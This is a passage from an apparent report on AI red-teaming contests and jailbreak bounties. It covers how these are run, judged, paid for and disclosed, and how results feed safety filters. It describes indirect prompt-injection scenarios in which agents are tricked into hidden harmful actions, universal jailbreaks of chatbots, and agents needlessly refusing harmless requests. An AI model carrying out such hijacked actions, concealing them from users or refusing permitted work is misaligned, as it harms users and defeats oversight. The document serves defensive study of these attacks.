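| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | About 3,000 in the first phase | 8,648 |
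| Models attacked during the contest | 22 | 2 | 13 |
| Separate filters | None added | Several, alone and combined | Switched off |

The row on filters matters most to anyone who wants to train or evaluate a filter. Dziemian and colleagues asked companies to turn off any filters they normally ran around their models, so the Arena's success rates reflect the models' own resistance. Microsoft set up 64 targets, each combining a model, a way of finding emails and a defence. Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 also asked people to get past a filter.

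The Arena had 41 scenarios, including four from a trial round that the reported results leave out. Each scenario specified what an innocent user had asked for, where the attacker's text would appear and what the agent should be tricked into doing. In one, the user asks an assistant to look for urgent email, and the attacker wants it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. The attacker also had to get the agent to give the user a final answer that didn't reveal the attack, because most users see only the answer and not the long record of what the agent did.

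Participants did not know which models they were attacking. Each saw the 13 models under a different set of random names, listed alphabetically, with the first selected by default. This spread participants across the models, and most models had between 130 and 160 different attackers. If the real names had been shown, participants might have concentrated on the most famous model or the one with the worst reputation, and a model could have looked safe because few people had attacked it.

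Gray Swan accepts adults from most countries and doesn't require them to show any expertise. Each entrant is limited to one account and may not use automated tools. The ban on automation keeps the contest fair and ensures that the data comes from people, but it also excludes the automated attacks that real attackers use.

### Feedback and judging

An organiser has to decide how much to tell participants about their failed attempts. In LLMail-Inject, participants never saw the assistant's reply. They got up to five yes-or-no results: whether their email was retrieved, whether it escaped detection, whether the assistant called the email tool, and whether the recipient and the content were right. Microsoft also explained how each defence worked. Few real attackers would know this much, so the contest probably overstates how quickly such filters fail in use. But this information helps participants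 design attacks for the specific filter, and the yes-or-no results double as training labels. The results also allow a finer comparison of defences: among teams that eventually succeeded, the first success took an average of 89 tries against the text classifier and 506 against the language model.

In the Arena, participants could try an attack and read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. The 271,588 tries, which Dziemian and colleagues call chats, led to 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded.

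The judging had two parts. An ordinary program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, for instance by comparing its tool call with the expected one. A language model then scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three written criteria, a simple form of rubric grading, with a pass mark of 7 for each. The model was not given the attacker's text, so that text should not have influenced its verdict. Most scenarios used both parts, but seven used only the program and two used only the language model.

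The program removes much of the disagreement that Anthropic found in 2022, since whether an agent sent an email is a matter of fact. The pass mark is less certain, because Dziemian and colleagues chose it from experience in earlier contests and did not tune it on this data. They also ran each attack only once, and when they later reran a selection of successful attacks, many failed on the same model.

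In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, AI judges gave instant verdicts, and participants who disagreed could appeal to human experts at the UK and US government institutes. Attackers could use appeals to correct judges that were too strict, but nobody had a reason to appeal when a judge wrongly counted an attempt as a success.

### How prizes steer effort

The 2025 contest had $171,800 in prizes, and Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* shows how the company divided it:

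| Prize | Amount | What earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards | $86,000 | Breaking many combinations of model and task |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | Each accepted break, at a rate that fell as the number of breaks rose |
| First breaks | $25,800 | Being the first to break one model on all of a week's tasks |
| Needless refusals | $10,000 | Finding harmless requests that agents refused |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | A first success, for the first 50 new entrants |

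A second break by the same person on the same model and task earned nothing extra. This only partly removed the incentive that had led Anthropic's crowdworkers to fill in templates, because a participant could still reuse one template across tasks. The prize for finding needless refusals was unusual, though it made up only about 6% of the prize money. It was useful because a filter needs harmless prompts that resemble attacks as well as real attacks, and here people searched for them on purpose.

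Other contests reward different things. Microsoft gave more points for harder targets and for solving them early, and a public leaderboard showed which targets few teams had solved. For a small contest at a hacker conference, Gray Swan's *def con 33* offered four $250 prizes for attacks that a panel found interesting. A panel can reward novelty, which an automatic count of successes can't measure well, but it couldn't read a million entries.

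Some people compete for work. The top ten in the 2025 contest got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK institute. By June 2025, Gray Swan had hired more than ten participants as contractors and paid out over $370,000 (Gray Swan, 2025). Counting only prize money, successful attacks are cheap, averaging about $2.80 each in the 2025 contest and $4.60 in the Arena, but they differ greatly in value.

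### Repeats and a few prolific attackers

A contest's total submission count usually includes many duplicates. The 461,640 submissions to Microsoft's contest contained 208,095 different texts, because teams often sent the same email to several targets.

Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates by computing an MD5 fingerprint of each text and deleting repeats for the same model and scenario. Changing even one comma produces a completely different fingerprint, so near-copies stayed in. The researchers later found 63 nearly identical successful attacks from one participant, which together had worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. In a count of weaknesses, these may be closer to one attack than to 63, but their repeated success also shows how much damage a single idea can do, which makes them the agent equivalent of a universal jailbreak.

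To prevent repeats in the second phase, held in March and April 2025, Microsoft added a blocklist that stopped attacks from the first phase and paraphrases of them. The attacks seem to have become harder to detect, since the original text classifier caught 60% of the working attacks from the first phase and 43% of those from the second. No attack in the second phase beat the stronger of the two models when all the defences were active. However, Microsoft had changed several defences at once, so it is impossible to say how much the blocklist or any other single change contributed.

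Repeated attempts waste reviewers' time, and they can do worse harm when used for training. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more prompt-injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may contain the same attack repeated many times.

A small group also often produces most of the data. In the Arena, the 50 most active people, 11% of the participants, accounted for about 88% of tries, of submissions and of successes. Anthropic's crowdworkers and the Roblox users whose messages the filter kept masking showed much the same pattern. One skilled person's absence could therefore noticeably change the result, even in a contest with hundreds of entrants.

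### What the success rates measure

In the Arena, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. Dziemian and colleagues calculated these rates by dividing successes by all attempts, including idle experiments. Dividing by submissions instead would raise the overall rate from 3.2% to 12.8%.

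Success rates in the 2025 contest depend heavily on whether they are calculated per user session or per attempt. Zou and colleagues report rates of 27.1% for indirect injections, 5.7% for attacks through direct chat, and 12.7% overall, but these count sessions, which can each include many attempts. The rate per attempt was only about 3.4%, or 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts. Comparing direct and indirect attacks within the contest is informative, but comparing its 27.1% with the Arena's 8.5% would be meaningless.

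Low success rates can also mislead when there are many attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000, so its 0.5% rate still means around 60 successes, and at least one attack worked in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. For every model, successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady pace, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. However, participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, information that real attackers seldom have.

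Running the same collected attacks on every model gives a fairer comparison. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them on all 13 models and two others. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks selected from successes against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A few attacks that beat a strong model can therefore be more useful as test data than many that beat a weak one.

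Zou and colleagues had built a similar benchmark from the 2025 contest. They applied a stricter judge to the successful attacks and sampled up to five for each pair of model and task, leaving 4,700 attacks. Most of the 19 models they tested broke the rules on nearly every task within 10 to 100 tries. Since every attack in the benchmark had already worked somewhere, these results measure how well existing attacks transfer, rather than how often new ones succeed.

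Human attacks may still be a harder test than standard benchmarks. Meta trained its SecAlign model to resist prompt injection, and fewer than 5% of attacks in earlier benchmarks succeeded against it. Those benchmarks mostly combine a few fixed templates with many situations. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the Microsoft contest on SecAlign, 32% succeeded.

### Who receives the attacks

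Microsoft published everything participants wrote in its LLMail-Inject contest, including failed attempts, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes the contest's aims as improving defences and raising awareness of the attacks. The text classifier was the only important component Microsoft withheld, and it released the classifier's result for every submission. Researchers can recheck the reported results, train their own filters, and separate the data by team so that near-copies of one attack don't end up in both the training and test sets.

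Gray Swan has been far more closed with its contest data. Zou and colleagues planned to release test cases from the 2025 contest but run the benchmark as a private leaderboard so that developers could not train on the attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues list that contest's data as unreleased.

After the Arena, each participating AI company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received the full data. The public got the software for running the scenarios, along with 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but failed on every closed model in the contest.

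Caution is reasonable because most of the withheld attacks might work on products in use. But because of how they were chosen, the 95 are among the least useful for testing a strong defence, and outsiders can't check the published success rates. Companies are also at a disadvantage, since Anthropic's competitors do not receive the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, which were the most likely to work on their own models. They can ask Gray Swan to test a model on the full benchmark and learn how often it fails, but they don't get the attacks to train on.

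Contest participants give up nearly all control over their entries. Gray Swan's terms grant the company and its partners an irrevocable licence to use and share entries "for any purpose", and Microsoft's terms were about as broad. Participants at least know they are supplying data, unlike a chatbot user whose conversation a filter has flagged by mistake.

The rules of the 2025 contest said that Gray Swan would not train its own defences on the attacks, but the company benefits from them in other ways. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which rates new models on safety tests, uses attacks from 19 public contests and counts 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. For November 2026, Gray Swan puts the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards on chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The test items are private, so readers have to trust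 the company's account of them.

### A smaller pool of attackers

Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform on 20 October 2026 with its largest prize pool so far, $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The opening contest again focused on indirect prompt injection, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company also runs private contests for AI developers, in which vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes test models without safeguards.

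Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work. In 2024, a clever attacker could usually break even the best-defended chatbots within about a day, and the most successful participant was a lawyer from Melbourne. Models have since become much more robust, and attacking an agent takes more technical skill because someone has to set up the environment and plant the attack in it. The platform's chat community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep people interested. The new platform offers beginners' exercises and training certificates, and he thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could still become competent fairly quickly.

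Gray Swan has a commercial interest in how people see this pool. It sells automated attack testing and a filter for agents, and its *Latest News* page announces a $40 million funding round. Its *Test Safety at Scale* page offers the contest platform to AI developers, promising more than 23,000 people who think differently from an internal team. A shortage of skilled attackers would make access to an established community more valuable. Still, Fredrikson's remark fits poorly with that sales pitch, which makes the remark somewhat more believable.

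The public numbers are not enough to settle the matter. Participation rose from 631 in the first contest to almost 2,000 in 2025, then fell to 464 in the Arena, but the 2025 contest offered more than four times as much money as either of the others. The number of people who can still beat the strongest models would be more informative, but Gray Swan has not published it.

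## Running a jailbreak bounty: scope, access, pay and secrecy

A jailbreak bounty pays people to report jailbreaks that meet stated conditions. It aims to collect a few serious jailbreaks, whereas contests collect hundreds of thousands of attacks, most of which fail. The company usually chooses who may take part, gives them a set of questions the chatbot should refuse to answer, and has them promise not to discuss what they find. The idea comes from software security, where companies have long paid outsiders to report flaws, but some of the usual terms don't work well for jailbreaks.

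### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

A software flaw usually sits in a particular piece of code, so an engineer can change the faulty lines and check that the attack no longer works. A jailbreak can't be fixed this way, because a model and its classifiers learn their behaviour from large numbers of examples. Developers usually respond by training a classifier on more examples, which can also change how it treats other messages.

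Anthropic had to make a repair of this kind in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way to make Claude Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a newly trained classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than before.

Success is also a matter of degree. One jailbreak may produce a vague answer to a single question, and another may produce expert answers to a hundred. Software security has an agreed way of scoring how serious a flaw is, but AI companies had none for jailbreaks. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. The score adds up four things:

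- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of it

If the first of these is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The company may set the final level above the calculated one but not below it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A bounty that pays by severity therefore has to keep checking what other tools and models can do.

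A jailbreak report can be dangerous because it contains a working method and often the harmful answers that prove it works. Even after one company blocks a jailbreak, it can still work on another company's model. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, for example, also worked on other companies' models.

Some security specialists think these differences matter less than they seem to, because a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) calls this view outcome-oriented. The view works well for hijacked AI agents, where there is a victim and a measurable loss, but less well for a chatbot that gives weapons instructions to the person who asked for them, since no one has broken into anything. That may be why companies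 accepted agent hijacking into their ordinary bounties while still turning jailbreaks away.

### From exclusion to standing programmes

OpenAI's 2023 bug bounty excluded jailbreaks. The rules of a later OpenAI programme give a reason: they describe disallowed content as "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". That wording comes from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

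In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak against a safety system it had not yet released. A second bounty, in May 2025, raised the limit to $25,000 and again gave invited researchers access to classifiers not yet deployed. The company now runs a standing programme that pays up to $35,000.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared seven companies and listed only Anthropic as paying for universal jailbreaks. Google's programme excluded them, Meta's covered only privacy and security problems, and xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had nothing. OpenAI's entry listed only an earlier scheme that gave researchers early access to models, with no announced payment. That entry soon went out of date, because OpenAI opened the first of a series of "bio bounties" the same month:

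- July 2025: OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers, each in a fresh chat. The first team to answer all ten with several prompts would get $10,000.
- September 2025: OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the same prizes but required the winning prompt to work without setting off moderation. A jailbreak now had to get past the filter as well as the model's training.
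- April 2026: OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the test to five questions, all on biology, and dropped the $10,000 prize. It covered the model only inside Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application.
- July 2026: OpenAI turned the series into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. It covers GPT-5.6 and later models.

In March 2026 OpenAI also launched a public Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of hijacked agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. Jailbreaks are outside its scope, and OpenAI refers people who find them to its private campaigns. It makes case-by-case exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The requirement for such steps resembles the old objection that a jailbreak has no line of code to fix, though OpenAI was by then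 paying for jailbreaks elsewhere.

Google has changed less. The Effective Altruism Forum post, written while the GPT-5.5 bounty was running, reports that Google still refused to reward policy-violating content and paid at most $20,000 for other AI flaws. But Google DeepMind and Meta now help pay for attacks by sponsoring Gray Swan's October 2026 contest. Kahn describes the contest as rewarding tactics for jailbreaking leading companies' models, although it opened with indirect prompt injection.

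Most smaller companies have no policy on jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues studied 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their rules. Of the policies that addressed jailbreaking, 27% accepted reports of it.

The table compares four programmes run by large companies. The two that exclude jailbreaks are there to show what ordinary terms look like.

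| Programme | Scope | Entry | Top reward for a jailbreak | Secrecy | Use of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, private bio bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biology questions | Application | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement | No terms in the announcement |
| Anthropic, model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biology questions | Application, then invitation | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement, including fixed jailbreaks | Indefinite use, including for model development |
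| Anthropic, security bounty | Software flaws | Open | None | Public disclosure once Anthropic agrees the timing | Full rights to use reports to address the flaws |
| Google, AI bounty | Security harm through AI products | Open | None ($20,000 for other flaws) | Allows public disclosure | Google coordinates with other organisations |

### Paying only for universal jailbreaks

Both jailbreak programmes pay their top reward only for a universal jailbreak, partly because it is more dangerous than a narrower one and partly because narrower ones are so numerous. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to jailbreaks that work in specific circumstances. A company that promised a large sum for each of these would be making an open-ended commitment. OpenAI's public bounty pays nothing, for example,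 for getting a model to use rude language or repeat what anyone could find with a search engine.

The companies test for universality differently. OpenAI's bio bounties have asked for one prompt that gets the model to answer every question on a fixed list. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also gives accepted testers a list, but it pays on a sliding scale according to how detailed and accurate the answers are. OpenAI's test is easier to understand in advance. However, OpenAI cut its list from ten questions to five, which makes the label "universal" weaker because a tester can more easily tune a prompt to five known questions than to ten.

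Whether requiring a universal jailbreak is too strict depends on how much a single answer would help an attacker. If building a weapon takes dozens of difficult steps, a jailbreak that explains one of them leaves most of the work undone. But one good answer could be enough for a group whose experts are stuck on a single step, and a bounty that pays only for universal jailbreaks would give nobody a reason to report the method that produced it.

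A stronger objection to paying only for complete jailbreaks is that narrow ones are useful data for training a filter. Someone whose prompt works on four questions out of five has found four texts that the classifier scored too low. If the rules pay nothing for that, the tester may withhold the method, hoping to complete it later, and the filter will keep missing those texts in the meantime.

Both programmes also cover only biology, and biology jailbreaks would be of little use for training, say, a filter against harassment. Anthropic's standing programme offers a larger reward than its 2024 bounty but has a narrower subject, since the earlier bounty also covered chemical, nuclear and cybersecurity risks. In July 2026 Anthropic opened a separate cybersecurity channel where researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5, but the announcement mentions no reward.

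### Who may take part

HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other companies, handles Anthropic's programme. Anthropic reviews applications as they arrive and sends invitations through HackerOne's site. It gives those accepted free access to a test copy of its latest model, protected by the same classifiers that customers face. In its first two bounties, testers attacked unreleased classifiers, which let Anthropic fix weaknesses before release. Testing the live system instead shows whether the filter still blocks jailbreaks months after release.

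OpenAI has made applying somewhat easier. In July 2025 it gave applicants less than two weeks to apply and asked for a track record and a 150-word plan. In its 2026 form it asks for a name, an affiliation and relevant experience, and it sets no closing date. Applicants must already have a ChatGPT account.

Vetting makes sense for this subject because the question list shows what the company considers dangerous, and a successful tester obtains detailed harmful answers. It also keeps the number of reports manageable. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, describes how GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after receiving large numbers of AI-written reports. Large technology companies also complain that poorly researched reports make real flaws harder to find, according to Garland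 (2026) in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*.

Invalid submissions would probably be a bigger problem for an open jailbreak bounty than for a software bounty. An engineer can test a supposed software exploit by running it, but when a supposed jailbreak produces a plausible-looking answer about biology, the company may need a biologist to check whether the answer is right.

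But an applicant's credentials are a weak guide to skill at jailbreaking. The most successful participant in Gray Swan's 2024 contest was a lawyer, who might have had little relevant experience to list on an application. The Effective Altruism Forum post suggests letting newcomers prove themselves in a test environment without sensitive material, with a language model grading their attempts. Public contests already give newcomers some opportunity to prove themselves, since companies can check their results. People rejected from a bounty can still attack the model, and they have less reason to tell the company what they find.

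### First finders, partial awards and low pay

In OpenAI's first three bio bounties, the $25,000 went to the first universal jailbreak. Software bounties have a similar rule. Anthropic's security bounty, for example, pays only the first person to report a given flaw, since a second report adds nothing. But OpenAI's rule would also have denied the prize to a second tester with an entirely different universal jailbreak, even though a different method gives the company new examples to train on. Testers may not have known whether the prize was still available, because the non-disclosure agreement covered findings and communications.

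The July 2026 announcement no longer mentions a first finder. Anthropic pays for each "novel" universal jailbreak, which rewards variety, but Anthropic decides whether two methods are different enough.

Both companies can pay something for partial results. OpenAI offers smaller awards "at our discretion", and Anthropic's sliding scale uses an internal grading rubric and the company's sole judgement. There is a case for this flexibility, because nobody can list in advance every way of half succeeding, and a published price list would encourage testers to do just enough to reach the next payment. But a tester cannot estimate what a partial result is worth before doing the work, and neither company's public terms describe an appeal. (In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, participants could appeal to human experts.)

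Suppose, as an invented example, that a skilled tester has a one-in-twenty chance of finding a universal jailbreak in 80 hours of work. A $25,000 prize is then worth $1,250 on average, or about $16 an hour, which is less than the $20 an hour that Anthropic paid people to review attacks in 2022. OpenAI's current $50,000 prize would raise the average to $31 an hour, but the tester would still have a 95% chance of earning nothing unless the company made a partial award. Testers do put in long hours for uncertain returns. In Anthropic's first classifier bounty, 183 people spent a total of more than 3,000 hours, and in its 2025 public challenge, 339 people took part and four teams shared $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

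OpenAI pays more for the worst software flaws than for jailbreaks. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company's security bounty pays a base reward of up to $100,000 in exceptional cases, and that bonuses added in November 2026 can bring the total to $172,000. An ordinary critical flaw in ChatGPT earns a base reward of up to $30,000, which is less than the reward for a universal jailbreak. The security programme is also more generous in offering a loyalty scheme and a multiplier for well-written reports. When OpenAI raised the rewards, it also topped up bounties awarded in the previous 30 days.

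OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty has paid very little so far. The Effective Altruism Forum post counts six rewarded reports, with an average payment of $250, the minimum, over the latest three months. (The post dates the programme to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it to the public.) Its writer thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but also considers that too few people may know about the programme, or that OpenAI may interpret its rules narrowly to save money. OpenAI publishes no record of which reports it accepted or why, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

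### Silence after a fix

Anthropic's security and jailbreak bounties have nearly opposite disclosure policies. The security bounty supports researchers' right to publish the software flaws they find, and asks them to agree the timing with the company first. The jailbreak bounty lets participants say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's permission to reveal any jailbreak, even one already fixed, or any details about the classifiers, questions, models or other testers. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements for its first three bio bounties covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

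Anthropic's severity scale includes a score for how easily an attacker could get a jailbreak. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores zero, and one that is already public gets the full score. Secrecy lowers the risk while a jailbreak still works. The case for secrecy is weaker after a fix, but someone who reads about a blocked method can still try small changes to it, or try it unchanged on another company's model.

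That last possibility is also a reason to tell the other company. Under its security bounty, Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. The jailbreak bounty's terms contain no such promise. A tester who found that a method also worked on a Google model would apparently need Anthropic's consent to warn Google. When several developers share a weakness, the secrecy rule therefore works against its own purpose.

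Secrecy also deprives the public of evidence about how strong a filter is. To judge a filter by its bounty, readers need to know how many people tried to break it, for how long, and how many full and partial awards the company made. Without these numbers, they may take a large advertised reward as a sign that the filter is strong. Publishing the numbers would not help an attacker much. The Effective Altruism Forum post calls for companies to also publish examples of accepted and rejected reports with the dangerous details removed, which would help testers avoid wasting time on reports that do not qualify.

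The terms also let Anthropic publish a tester's jailbreak while the tester has to stay silent about it. Anthropic may use, store, share or publish everything that participants submit, "indefinitely in furtherance of its safety research, model development, and related purposes", and owes them nothing further for this.

A long licence is useful because a jailbreak can serve as training data and later as a regression test for each new filter. If the right expired after a year, the company would have to discard its best test cases. The clause also covers data submitted to Anthropic's "products and services" in connection with the programme, which seems to include failed attempts typed into the test model. If so, Anthropic gets thousands of near misses while paying only for the few successes, which makes the bounty a cheaper source of data than its headline reward suggests. However, "model development"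 is a broad term, and a narrower one limited to safety classifiers and their tests would meet most of the same needs.

### Legal protection for testers

People who attack a chatbot without an invitation can get into trouble with the law or the company. In the United States, the main legal worry is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under that law. But in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, says that the policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research. Getting a chatbot to write something forbidden may not count as security research.

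A company can also close a tester's account, which costs it nothing and doesn't require going to court. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who expose flaws.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that companies make two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed established practices for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect the same researchers from account bans. Its most important condition was that companies should not be the only judges of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies.

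That condition is hard to apply in practice, because a person who wants weapons instructions can claim to be doing research, and the company has to decide quickly whether to cut off access. A vetted bounty avoids this problem by identifying testers beforehand. Anthropic also gives its testers a separate model for authorised red-teaming, which makes their attempts easier to tell apart from real misuse. Independent researchers, whose work the safe-harbour proposals are meant to protect, have neither advantage.

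In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) introduced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that companies using its platform can adopt. Those that do agree not to take legal action against good-faith testers and to support them if someone else does. The promise covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures, which HackerOne's older version for software did not specifically address.

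According to HackerOne's guide, new programmes have the software safe harbour switched on by default, but each company has to choose the AI version. Adopting it does not change what a programme accepts, so a company can display the badge and still exclude jailbreaks. The guide describes protection from legal action but does not mention protection from account bans, the other half of the 2024 proposal. It says a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, they should look to best practices and standards, but the guide does not name anyone to settle the dispute.

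In its security policy of May 2026, Anthropic still promised safe harbour to people who act in good faith "in our sole determination". It put jailbreaks out of the policy's scope but asked people to report them by email. Someone who tests a jailbreak in order to report it therefore cannot be sure the promise covers the testing.

### Jailbreaks that arrive outside a bounty

Many people who find a jailbreak do not know where to send it. For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They found that many AI researchers had never heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels. The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, and most did not systematically collect details that developers need to reproduce a problem, such as the model's version and whether the person used a website or an app. They think this confusion is one reason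 people post jailbreaks on social media.

FLARE-AI is a single form that can send one report to several developers and incident databases. It has six required fields and shows further questions only where they apply. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a similar system, where a coordination centre tags each report and companies subscribe to the tags for their own models. Either system would help most with jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. But a bounty participant bound by Anthropic's terms would need permission before submitting a jailbreak from the programme.

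A third party can also buy jailbreaks. Mozilla runs a programme called 0DIN that pays for weaknesses in AI models from any developer. In Longpre and colleagues' comparison, 0DIN has a short form of ten fields, coordinates with other organisations and allows public disclosure, but does not accept anonymous reports. A third-party buyer lets researchers sell jailbreaks of models whose developers pay nothing for them, and it can warn several companies about the same method. It also accumulates attacks that may still work, so researchers and developers have to trust its security and its choice of whom to tell. The developer may get a description of the method without the hundreds of failed attempts that led to it.

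Some researchers prefer to publish their jailbreaks. Pliny, a pseudonymous researcher known for doing so, posted an alleged bypass of Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic replied that the material gave no meaningful help towards sophisticated cyberattacks. Publication let other people examine the claim, but it would also have given attackers the method if Anthropic was wrong.

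The Amazon report shows how much can depend on such a judgement. The US government learned of the report and, on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. It said that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. When Anthropic tested the reported behaviour, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it named could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

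Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor, but a severity scale requires evidence like its comparison with other models. If there had been an agreed scale, the company and the government could have argued about a score. The episode also made unofficial reports matter more to Anthropic. The Decoder reports that, as part of the changes that came with the model's return, the company set up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock and opened a new HackerOne channel for cyber jailbreaks.

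In July 2026 Pliny reportedly claimed to have a universal jailbreak and held it back for private disclosure. Private disclosure gives a developer time to respond before attackers can copy the method. But until the developer or Pliny publishes details, nobody else can check whether the jailbreak was universal or worked at all.

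## Deciding whether an attempt succeeded

The organiser of a contest or bounty has to decide whether each attempt worked to determine what to pay the tester. If the attempt goes into a training set, it also needs a label, either forbidden or allowed. The verdict and the label can differ, because payment depends on what the chatbot revealed, while the label for an input classifier depends on what the user was asking for.

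Suppose that the school from the earlier example forbids its chatbot to explain how to bake bread, and offers a prize to any pupil who gets a recipe:

| Pupil's message | Chatbot's answer | Prize | Training label for the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coded request for a recipe | A recipe | Yes | Forbidden |
| A coded request for a recipe | A refusal | No | Forbidden |
| A question reworded until it is only about yeast | Facts about yeast | No | Allowed |

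The second pupil earns nothing, but their message is as good an example of disguised intent as the first pupil's. The third message is the risky one to train on. It came from someone trying to beat the filter, but it no longer contains the forbidden request, so a classifier that learns to block it will also block innocent questions about yeast.

Anthropic had this problem with attacks it generated using language models. Sharma and colleagues first accepted any attack that drew a harmful answer, but many of those answers had little to do with the original question. Classifiers trained on these attacks did worse in the company's automated tests and blocked too many harmless messages. The researchers then kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with an unfiltered answer to the original question. Failed attempts are therefore useful training data only if they still contain the forbidden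 request. The overlap rule is a crude way to ensure this, since it would also discard the second pupil's message.

### Grading against a rubric

Anthropic's 2024 bounty paid testers according to how many of ten forbidden questions their jailbreak answered, so the company had to define an answer. It used rubric grading, which scores an answer against a list of the specific items that a truly harmful answer would contain. Sharma and colleagues describe the process:

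1. Researchers put the question to a helpful-only model, a version of the model without safety training, and collect five answers.
2. A language model picks out the key phrases in each answer and groups them by topic. An answer usually has 8 to 18 topics. The model leaves out general knowledge, safety advice and words from the question itself, so that repeating the question earns nothing.
3. The model merges the five lists into one rubric, keeping the topics that most of the answers share.
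4. The researchers work out how much of the rubric the unfiltered answers cover on average. This is usually about two-thirds, because no single answer mentions everything.
5. When a tester submits an answer, a language model reads the tester's prompt, works out how the answer may be disguised and writes instructions for decoding it. A further step uses those instructions to put the answer into plain English.
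6. A language model compares the decoded answer with the rubric and gives one point for each topic it covers.
7. The answer counts as a success if it scores at least half the unfiltered average.

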